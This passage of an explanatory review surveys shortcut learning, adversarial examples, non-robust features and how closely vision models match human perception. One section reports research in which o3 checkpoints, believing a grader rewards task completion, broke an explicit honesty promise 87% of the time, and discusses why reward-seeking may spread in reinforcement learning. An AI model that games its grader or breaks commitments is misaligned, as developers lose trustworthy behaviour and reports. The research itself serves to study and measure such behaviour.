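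Larger models can be more likely to adopt a shortcut. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave language models prompts containing worked examples in which an irrelevant cue went with a particular answer, and found that larger models were more likely to follow the cue. This may partly be a side effect of learning better from prompts, since worked examples are meant to show the model a pattern to follow.

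The cleanest comparison of sizes comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on many small datasets. Each is meant to teach one behaviour but can also teach something unintended. Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers released all its training data, sometimes answers ordinary questions with computer code if they contain formal words such as "elucidate". That word appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. If someone asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 denies that he did. Its training data also includes about 250 questions of this form about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Murray and colleagues confirmed that these examples were the cause by training models without them, or with added questions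 about true inventions and correct answers. Both changes made the false denials less common.

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same examples at this stage. Murray and colleagues compared how much the three sizes relied on three cues. They added each cue to questions that otherwise stayed the same and counted how much more often the unintended behaviour appeared. The cues were the use of Malay or Indonesian, which made answers shorter; the phrase "Write a Python function", which made the model drop its usual introduction; and a background story about a character, which changed the format of answers to mathematics problems. The smallest model followed the cues most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them, and Murray and colleagues saw no obvious trend with size. Three cues in one family of models is a small sample, but a strong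 effect would have been visible across a fiftyfold range of sizes.

These results are consistent with each other if a model's reliance on a shortcut depends mostly on whether its training data contradict that shortcut. A larger model trained on the same one-sided data learns much the same shortcut. More capable models may rely less on shortcuts because their developers usually give them more varied data as well as more parameters.

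### When the grader's wishes become the shortcut

Varied data cannot contradict every shortcut. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do the task as its developers intended, or learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second strategy reward-seeking. This strategy makes what the grader rewards a decision feature, because the model's behaviour depends on what it believes will score well.

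Reward-seeking differs from exploiting a badly designed reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing agent that earned a high reward by spinning a boat in circles, which nobody intended. The agent had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might consider cheating on a programming test but write honest code, as the developers wanted, only because it decides that the grader would probably catch it.

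Because reward-seeking and honest work look the same whenever the grader rewards honest work, Højmark and colleagues measured it by changing what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents according to which the grader prefers one thing and the developers another, and trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If *R* is how often a copy shows behaviour *f*, then the size of the effect is

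Δ = logit *R*(grader wants *f*, developers do not) − logit *R*(developers want *f*, grader does not)

where logit *R* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. When they tried the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the developers, it identified the right party in a set of short programming tasks.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader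 rewards completion rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and about 68 in the later one. The late version already broke its promises often before it read any documents, so the result mainly shows how far believing that the grader rewards honesty could restrain it.

The other tests concerned harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader's style rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. All the versions were the same model after different amounts of training, so the result concerns training compute, not the number of parameters.

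vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The evidence that reward-seeking grows over ordinary training therefore comes mainly from o3. Højmark and colleagues did find a large increase in another model, gpt-oss-120b, after training it specifically to cheat on tests: the average shift towards the grader's preference went from 33 to 86 percentage points.

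Why would such a trait spread? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes under natural selection. Suppose that a model's possible responses differ in how much of some trait *t* they have, and that a training step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor *w* before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. The average amount of the trait then changes by

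Cov(*w*, *t*) / E[*w*]

where Cov is the covariance, positive when responses with more of the trait tend to receive larger factors. The trait need not cause the reward. In a simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action, traits that merely went along with quality still became more common. If 20% of responses have a trait and each step favours them by a factor of 1.2, the share grows to 23% after one step and 61% after ten.

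Reward-seeking can increase reward in any task that has a grader, whereas a cue such as "elucidate" helps in only a few. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, even if the model rarely reasons that way at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which researchers can use to test such arguments.

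If more varied training does favour reward-seeking, the usual remedy for shortcuts could backfire. Varied data reduce a model's reliance on a background or a phrase by supplying exceptions, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward meets no exceptions in training, which corresponds to λ = 0 in the XOR example. Training on more kinds of task removes the competing local cues and leaves two strategies that work on every task: doing what the developers meant and doing what the grader rewards.

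### Wrong reasons and unrecognisable reasons

Nearly all these shortcuts are easy to understand once someone has found them. People use umbrellas as a clue to the weather, and exam candidates think about what the examiner wants. Few people would treat "elucidate" as a request for code, but it is easy to explain that Tülu 3 does. A reviewer who knew that a model had relied on one of these features could reject its decision. The models relied on the wrong features, but people can recognise them. Evidence that larger models keep their shortcuts therefore does not show that their decisions depend more on unfamiliar features.

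But people may know mainly the shortcuts that they can recognise because those are the ones their methods can find. Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 errors. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of them to a shortcut and named the misleading feature. Human reviewers agreed in 194 of those cases, and 124 of those passed the test with generated pictures. The collection therefore excludes any shortcut that neither GPT-4o nor a person could put into words. The 124 cases are 1.1% of the errors, and nobody knows how many of the others were caused by such shortcuts. Most may be ordinary mistakes about difficult pictures.

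The method Murray and colleagues used to trace behaviour back to training data has a similar limit. A language model describes every question and answer in the data with short phrases such as "uses formal vocabulary", and the method then searches for phrases associated with the unwanted behaviour. It can find a cue that no developer had noticed, as it did with "elucidate", but only if one of those phrases describes the cue.

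The theory also gives no reason to expect that people could recognise the shortcuts. In the XOR example, the network relies on the shortcut because a weighted sum of the inputs is enough to detect it. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that their results do not depend on which directions in the input carry the signal and the shortcut. The shortcut could therefore be spread across all the inputs, and the network would learn it just as fast. A person would easily spot a third number that nearly always matches the label, but could easily miss a slight correlation with the label spread across thousands of numbers.

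Murray and colleagues documented a failure that may be of this less legible kind. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues rewrote a similar question, about 2+5=7, in dozens of ways and ran each version 20 times. The model wrongly said no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and "Does 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it valid that 2+5=7?" or "Can 2+5=7?". Putting brackets around the sum also removed the error. They could see no clear pattern in which wordings or formats caused it.

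People can read every character of these questions, but nobody has said what property separates the ones Haiku gets wrong. There may be a simple rule that someone will eventually notice, and then people could learn it as easily as the others. Or Haiku's answer may depend on many small influences that add up differently for each wording, like the 400 faint features in the earlier example, in which case no short description would capture the pattern.

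## Do models use patterns that people cannot see?

The 400 faint features in the earlier example were invented, but the best evidence that real models use something similar comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. For an image, the attacker works out how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's output, nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error, and repeats. A photograph of a dog looks the same to a person afterwards, but the model may now answer "frog" with high confidence.

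An attack like this changes the model's decision by changing the image, so it shows that the decision depends on something too faint for people to notice, but not what that something is. The attacker may have added a pattern that occurs in real photographs of frogs, in which case the model has learned something true about frogs that people have not. Or the attacker may only have found a flaw in this network that has nothing to do with frogs.

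### Useful features and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that the patterns are real. With the label *y* and the scaled feature *f*(*x*) defined as before, they call a feature ρ-useful if

E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, which means that it tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still tends to agree after the worst change an attacker can make:

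E[ min over δ in Δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here δ is the change and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may choose from. A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this test even when γ is zero, as the weak features in the example from Tsipras and colleagues do. The definitions depend on human perception only through the choice of Δ, which researchers usually restrict to changes too small for people to notice.

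### Two altered datasets

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and ships. For one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset meant to contain only robust features. They first used adversarial training, attacking each image before the network learned from it, so that the network came to rely on features that survive attack. Then, for each training photograph *x*, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to *x*. They gave the new image the label of *x*. The starting photograph was unrelated to that label, so the only useful features in the new image should be those the robust network uses.

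They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they used the same method to build another dataset from an ordinary network. The table shows each network's accuracy on the original test photographs. The stronger attack, if spread evenly, would change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by about 2 steps out of 255.

| Training | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
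|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the "robust" dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing the data was enough to make an ordinarily trained network much harder to fool, which suggests that part of the weakness comes from what the photographs contain. But this protection mostly failed when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a larger attack in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The network trained on the "robust" dataset scored 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one.

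In the other, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, say, a dog and chose a new label for it, such as "frog". They altered the photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, until an ordinary network classified it as a frog, then added it to a new training set with that label. To a person, the photographs in this set look mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on the set and tested the network on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

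With new labels chosen at random, the network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. Visible features were of almost no use to it, because the images of each class, such as dogs, were spread evenly over all ten labels. The attack might still have added slight traces of the new class's visible features, so a second, harder test gave every class one fixed wrong label, with all dogs labelled as frogs. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to call dogs frogs and score close to zero on ordinary test images, but this network scored 43.7%.

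This is the strongest evidence that patterns people cannot see can help predict what a photograph shows. The network could have learned to recognise frogs only from the tiny changes in its training set, and it then recognised frogs in unaltered photographs. If the changes had only exploited a quirk of the original network, the new one would have learned nothing about frogs from them. The patterns also cannot be accidents of the original training photographs, because the test photographs were new.

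The result also held on a nine-class version of ImageNet, with accuracies of 87.9% for random labels and 64.4% for fixed wrong ones. Those figures are harder to compare with chance, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories. In repeats of the CIFAR-10 experiment, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% and 33.4%, while Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 46.8% and 21.9%. All of these are well above the 10% expected by chance, but they vary enough that no single figure should be treated as the amount of information in the invisible patterns. The experiment shows that such patterns are enough for many correct decisions, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when visible features are also available.

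### Fragments of familiar things

Springer and colleagues accept that the patterns are predictive but doubt that they are as unfamiliar as they look. A pattern that people cannot see could be a quirk of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise. It could also be a small piece of something familiar, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that looks meaningless in isolation. They call this second possibility entanglement.

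To test this, they took networks trained on the relabelled photographs, which should have learned only non-robust features, and tested them on images built to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random labels scored between 21% and 23%, depending on how robust a network they had used to build the test images. The network trained with fixed wrong labels provides a stricter test, because any visible features it had learned would lower its score. It scored only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, but 22% to 24% on nine-class ImageNet, where guessing evenly among the classes would score 11%.

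So there is some entanglement, but these scores are too low to account for most of what the networks learned. The test also assumes that the images contain no non-robust features, but Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on such images still learned non-robust features. They suggest this happens because robust features are themselves built from many non-robust ones, which would be another form of entanglement.

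If that is right, some of the invisible patterns are traces of features that people already use. A network that relies on these traces would be detecting a familiar feature from detail too fine for the eye to see, and a reviewer might reasonably accept "it has whiskers" as the reason for its decision. But the reviewer still couldn't check that reason by looking at the image, because an attacker can remove the traces while leaving the whiskers visible.

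### Features and bugs

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that every adversarial example exploits a real feature. Crawford and colleagues call the ones that do not "adversarial bugs" and propose a way to tell them apart. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average the copies' answers. If an altered image changes the copies' answers as well, the attack has probably changed a feature of the data that all of them learned. If it fools only its target, it is probably a bug. Their measure is

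JS(copies' answer to the original, copies' answer to the altered image) / *r*

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of label probabilities differ, and *r* is its average for pairs of ordinary images with the same two labels. A value near 0 indicates a bug. At a value of 1, the copies treat the altered image as though it really belonged to the other class.

Small attacks relied heavily on bugs. When each colour value could change by only 1 step out of 255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. That share fell to 14.5% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps, a common size in robustness tests. For the adversarially trained network, the share was still 36.6% at 8 steps and fell to 3.5% at 32.

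Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made bugs deliberately by searching for changes that fooled the target but not the copies. The target correctly classified 85.7% of them after a random flip, crop, rotation or change of colour, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. When they built the relabelled training sets out of bugs, the resulting networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. This strengthens the original result because it shows that the relabelling procedure teaches a network nothing when the changes contain no real pattern.

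The measure assumes that a real feature is one that every copy learns, so a predictive pattern that only one copy happened to learn would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between real features and bugs.

### Do other kinds of training find the same patterns?

The relabelled datasets come from networks trained to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the patterns also help networks that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in missing patches or removing noise. For each of four training methods, they divided a network's accuracy with only one kind of feature by its accuracy with ordinary images, and they took the lowest of the four ratios as the measure of that feature's usefulness. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features scored 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet,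 the scores were 0.672 and 0.134.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not really useful, and compare them to shortcuts that work for only one training method. That conclusion depends on defining a useful feature as one that helps every method. These features still predict the labels of ordinary photographs, which is all that a classifier's training rewards. The study does show that networks share visible features much more than invisible ones. Consistent with this, attacks carried over well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Capable models that learn in different ways may therefore come to use the same visible features but different invisible ones.

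### An explanation from crowded networks

There is also a rival account of why the changes look like noise. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit superposition, because features packed into the same units overlap. If the attacker activates each overlapping feature *i* by a small amount δ*ᵢ*, and that feature overlaps the target feature by ε*ᵢ*, the target's activity rises by

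Σ δ*ᵢ* ε*ᵢ*

With 100 features, a δ of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, the contributions add up to 1, though no single feature contributes more than 0.01. The change looks meaningless because the features the attacker nudges share only where the network stores them. A person might recognise each of them.

In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded on a small network with enough room to keep its features apart. The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet vary superposition in them and measure the effect. Sparse autoencoders did reconstruct the activity of adversarially trained image classifiers more accurately than that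 of normally trained ones, which would be expected if adversarial training had reduced superposition.

The relabelled photographs are harder for this account to explain. A new network could learn about frogs from the overlaps between another network's features only if it arranged its own features in a similar way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* suggests that it might, because correlations in the data constrain how any network arranges its features.

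The two accounts may also be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks on 30 strong and 70 weak artificial features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to represent. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacks were several times larger than any value a weak feature could take, so keeping the weak features offered little benefit.

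### How much counts as a cat?

Attacks usually start from a photograph, but a network can also be confident that pure noise is a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use this to measure the dimension of a machine's concept. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. They define a network's concept of a cat as the set of all images that it considers a cat with a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they start with random noise, adjust the pixels until the probability passes 0.9, and repeat from new noise. They then find the variance λ of the samples along each principal direction and compute the participation ratio,

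*d* = (Σ λ*ⱼ*)² / Σ λ*ⱼ*²

which is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all of them.

In an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy, each concept had about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50's concepts had more than 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than people would.

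They believe that this explains adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly the whole space is close to every image. In a simplified model that treats the concept as an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the concept includes the term (3,072 − *d*)/6, which is 510 when *d* is 10 and 2 when *d* is 3,060.

If the explanation is right, networks that resist attacks better should have concepts with fewer dimensions. This was true across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, although nobody had trained them to have such concepts. More robust models therefore come closer to people, but not very close. The most robust had concepts of about 250 dimensions, 25 times the figure for photographs. One network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from concepts of 80 to 140 dimensions. Nearly all other samples looked like noise, including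 every sample from a network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images.

The comparison with people is indirect, though. The human figure describes a collection of photographs, because nobody measured which of all possible images people would call a cat. People also recognise sketches, cartoons and badly degraded pictures, so their concept must be broader than the photographs. Starting from noise makes noisy samples more likely. Nearly all of these images would never turn up in practice, so the measure describes which images a network would classify as a cat better than how it classifies real ones.

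### Does scale help?

Training on a lot of data does not seem to be enough to reduce the number of dimensions in a model's concepts. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from a massive dataset. With images as small as CIFAR-10's, its concepts of a cat and a truck still had about 2,650 dimensions. With full-sized images, its concept of "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000, no fewer than its concept of a string of random letters had.

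The broadest study of scale points in a more hopeful direction, but it measures something else. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models and recorded how often an altered image made a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. Their fit is

attack success (%) = −13.39 log₁₀(parameters) + 141.18

which gives 42.1% for a model with 25 million parameters and 20.7% for one with 1 billion. Larger models also tend to have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two, a tenfold increase in model size lowered attack success by 12.5 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in data by only 0.5. The fit leaves out a lot, however. It predicts about 20% for the largest version of DINOv2, which has 1.14 billion parameters and learned from carefully selected images, but the measured figure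 was 10.3%.

The "attacks" in this average include random changes of colour and contrast, geometric shapes laid over the picture, noise and blur, and artistic renditions. Nobody optimised them against a particular model, and people can generally see them. The fit therefore shows that larger models recognise things under a wider range of visible conditions, as people do. In a small comparison, six people identified more than 93% of the pictures under the heaviest geometric mask, while the best models identified about 87%. These results don't show whether larger models rely less on patterns that people cannot see, because a model could get better at handling blur and masks while still using those patterns just as much.

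Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger ImageNet models generally resisted optimised attacks better. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks also improved with more parameters and data, but the trend levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images then fooled people too. Scale seems to help networks whose training penalises non-robust features. Ordinary training has no such penalty. The ResNet-50 whose concepts filled most of the image space classified 76.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 0% under attack.

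A general resemblance to people also does little to protect a model from attack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure how closely a model matches brain recordings or human behaviour. Each model was also attacked with optimised changes of up to 1 step out of 255. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness under the stronger ones.

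Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including the tests with conflicting shape and texture that Hermann and colleagues used. Models that relied on shape tended to be more robust. Many of the faint, easily reversed patterns may lie in texture, which would explain this, but a correlation across existing models can't establish it. On many of the behavioural benchmarks, models that scored higher tended to be less robust to the stronger attacks, so a model can match people's answers fairly well while basing its own on patterns they cannot see.

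### What doctors cannot see in medical images

Networks can find things in unaltered medical images that experts miss. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Delavari and colleagues later found five differences between male and female eyes that probably explain part of this result.

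It has been harder to explain how models detect race in X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, published in 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported. On X-rays from outside the training data, the networks had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists do not know how to read race from an X-ray. Predictions from the obvious proxies were far worse, with an AUC of 0.55 for body mass index and 0.61 for the patient's diagnoses. The networks still predicted race well after the team filtered out so much of the image that people could no longer tell it was an X-ray.

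In 2024, William Lotter found that, in two large collections of chest X-rays, technical differences in how hospitals had taken and processed the images influenced the networks' predictions of race. To that extent, the networks had learned a shortcut that people can understand, much like the one that revealed which hospital took an X-ray. The rest of the signal they use to predict race remains unexplained.

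These networks were trained to predict race, so their success does not show that a network trained to find disease uses the same information. Showing that it does requires an intervention. Lotter corrected for the technical differences, without using any information about patients' race, and a diagnostic model became less likely to miss disease in groups that it had underdiagnosed. So some of what the radiologists could not see had been affecting the model's diagnoses.

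## Do more accurate vision models look at what people look at?

A network that can tell a patient's sex from an image of the retina must use something that doctors overlook. But most image recognition involves objects that people recognise easily, such as dogs and shovels. Researchers can therefore ask people which parts of a photograph matter and check whether the same parts affect a model's answer. If models become more accurate by using features that people do not use, the parts that affect a model's answer should match people's choices less closely as models improve.

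### From clicks to a score

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) took its human data from two games. In Clicktionary, one player selects the regions of a photograph that seem most important for recognising the object. Those regions appear on a blank canvas for a second player, who tries to identify the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe is the same, except that the second player is a neural network called VGG16. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player selects it. Clicktionary covers 200 ImageNet photographs, and ClickMe covers 196,499 others.

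For the models, Fel and colleagues used the simplest kind of attribution map, the gradient. For each pixel *xⱼ*, it gives the rate at which the model's score *f* changes when that pixel changes very slightly:

∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*xⱼ*

They then ranked the pixels in both maps by importance and calculated the correlation *ρ* between the rankings. People do not fully agree with one another either. When the researchers split the players into random halves, the two halves' maps had a correlation of 0.66, so they defined a model's agreement with people as

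*ρ*(model's map, people's map) / 0.66

A model with 38% agreement therefore has a raw correlation of about 0.25.

### The trade-off

That 38%, from DenseNet121, was the highest score among the 84 networks that Fel and colleagues tested. DenseNet121 was of middling accuracy, and agreement with people fell among more accurate networks. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which classified only 63% correctly. People mostly selected animals' faces and the parts that show what an object is for, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings. The Clicktionary maps showed a similar trade-off between accuracy and agreement.

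In a third test, which did not need gradients, Fel and colleagues hid the Clicktionary photographs behind noise and revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that players had considered important. They gave 199 people 550 milliseconds per picture to decide whether it showed an animal, tested the networks on the same task, and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. BagNet33, one of the least accurate networks, had the curve that best matched people's. However, pictures that are mostly noise are unusual for a network, so the curves may partly reflect how well each network tolerates noise.

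In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) also compared models with the ClickMe maps. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 agreed best with people, capturing about half of the variation in their maps, and agreement dropped sharply among more accurate models. Those models exploited features such as background textures, overall image statistics, and even labels and watermarks. People don't use a watermark to recognise an animal, but a reviewer could easily recognise it as a bad reason. Much of this divergence may therefore consist of shortcuts that people can understand. Fel and colleagues likewise thought that recent gains in accuracy might come partly from shortcuts in ImageNet.

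### Predicting activity in the visual cortex

Researchers also compare models with biological vision by recording from a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. They show the same pictures to the monkey and to a model, and fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the model's internal activity. They score the model by how well the formula predicts responses to new pictures. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, collects many such results.

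On Brain-Score, Linsley and colleagues found that more accurate models predicted these neurons better until accuracy on ImageNet reached about 70%, when the best models explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, the best predictions got worse as accuracy rose. The researchers found the same reversal in a second set of recordings, for which they tested hundreds of models from a public library. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a network from 2019.

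Among the models below the turning point in the second set, those with higher accuracy and more training data tended to predict the neurons' responses better. Above it, no design choice, including the number of parameters, the number of layers, the training data and the type of architecture, explained the differences between models. This result fits a plateau at least as well as a decline, because if scale steadily made models less like the brain, those with more parameters or training data should have had lower scores.

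The second set of recordings is also small. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys, each of which saw 14 pictures. The neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces, though they also responded to other objects.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found no decline. Instead of collecting finished models, which differ in many ways at once, they trained more than 600 themselves and varied the size and the amount of data systematically. If *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations, their fitted curves are

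match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^−0.16
match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 *C*^−0.06

where the match to behaviour measures whether a model confuses the same objects as primates do. The match to neurons levels off at 0.48. The match to behaviour keeps rising towards 1, but so slowly that halving the remaining mismatch takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their models mostly on ImageNet and a dataset of similar size, so the match to neurons could still decline in models trained on far more data.

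In one newer family of vision models, larger models predict human brain activity slightly better. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on 1.7 billion images for *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They then used the models to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity rose from 0.096 for the smallest model to 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107 for the larger ones. The trend is statistically reliable, but a fiftyfold increase in size raised the correlation by only 0.011.

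Like a probe, the linear formula can use activity that doesn't affect the model's answer, so even a clear decline would not show that the model's decision features had become less like people's.

### More human mistakes

Mistakes are better evidence about decisions. If a model gets the same pictures wrong as people do, it may find the same things difficult. But two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures by chance, so researchers use error consistency, which corrects for this:

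κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both classify it correctly or both misclassify it. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared the mistakes of 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. On five of the sets, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, more accurate models made more human-like mistakes. CLIP's mistakes were the most human-like, followed closely by those of other models trained on very large datasets. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes.

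Models had overtaken people in accuracy on those 12 sets, and error consistency is a poor measure when that happens. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a model 95%. Chance agreement is again 68%. Even if the person misclassifies every picture that the model does, they agree on only 75% of pictures, and κ is 0.22. A superhuman model can therefore get a low score because it makes few mistakes. This problem will become more common, since *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best vision models now match or outperform people even on distortions that were probably absent from their training data.

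The strongest evidence that scale makes models more human-like comes from ViT-22B, a Google model with 22 billion parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) tested it on the same altered pictures, and one version had higher error consistency with people than any earlier model. When shape and texture conflicted, ViT-22B classified pictures by shape in 87% of cases, compared with 96% for people and roughly 20% to 30% for most models.

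Shape bias has limits as a measure, however. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that it leaves out pictures for which the model's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a model that usually gives some third answer could still have a high shape bias. A preference for shape also doesn't guarantee human-like vision in other respects. Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training made networks favour shape more, but turning a picture by 90 degrees still caused a 50% drop in their accuracy.

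Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the pictures from the 2021 study by how difficult people found them. They left out those that people could not recognise at all, and divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. Models that had learned from both pictures and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. For models trained on pictures alone, the ranking depended on how difficult the pictures were. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, are often more accurate on clear pictures than the older convolutional type. Their mistakes were less human-like than those of convolutional networks when the distortion was mild, but more human-like when it was severe. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

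### Similar mistakes, different regions

A model's mistakes can become more human-like while its maps become less so, partly because the two tests use different pictures. A silhouette has no texture inside its outline, so a model that recognises it must use the outline. An ordinary photograph has outline, texture and background. A large model may have learned to use outlines when it has nothing else, but still rely on the background when there is one. In that case it has learned to use more of the features that people use, but still relies on others that people don't use.

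Different features can also lead to the same answer for the same picture. Xu and colleagues point out that shape and texture usually go together, so a model that relies on texture will often agree with a person who relies on shape. The model and the person can also make mistakes on the same picture, since a dog half hidden in the dark is hard to recognise by either its fur or its outline. The same problem affects similarity judgements, in which people and models decide which things are alike. Human-like mistakes make a model more predictable, but a reviewer cannot tell from them alone which features the model used.

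### How far to trust the maps

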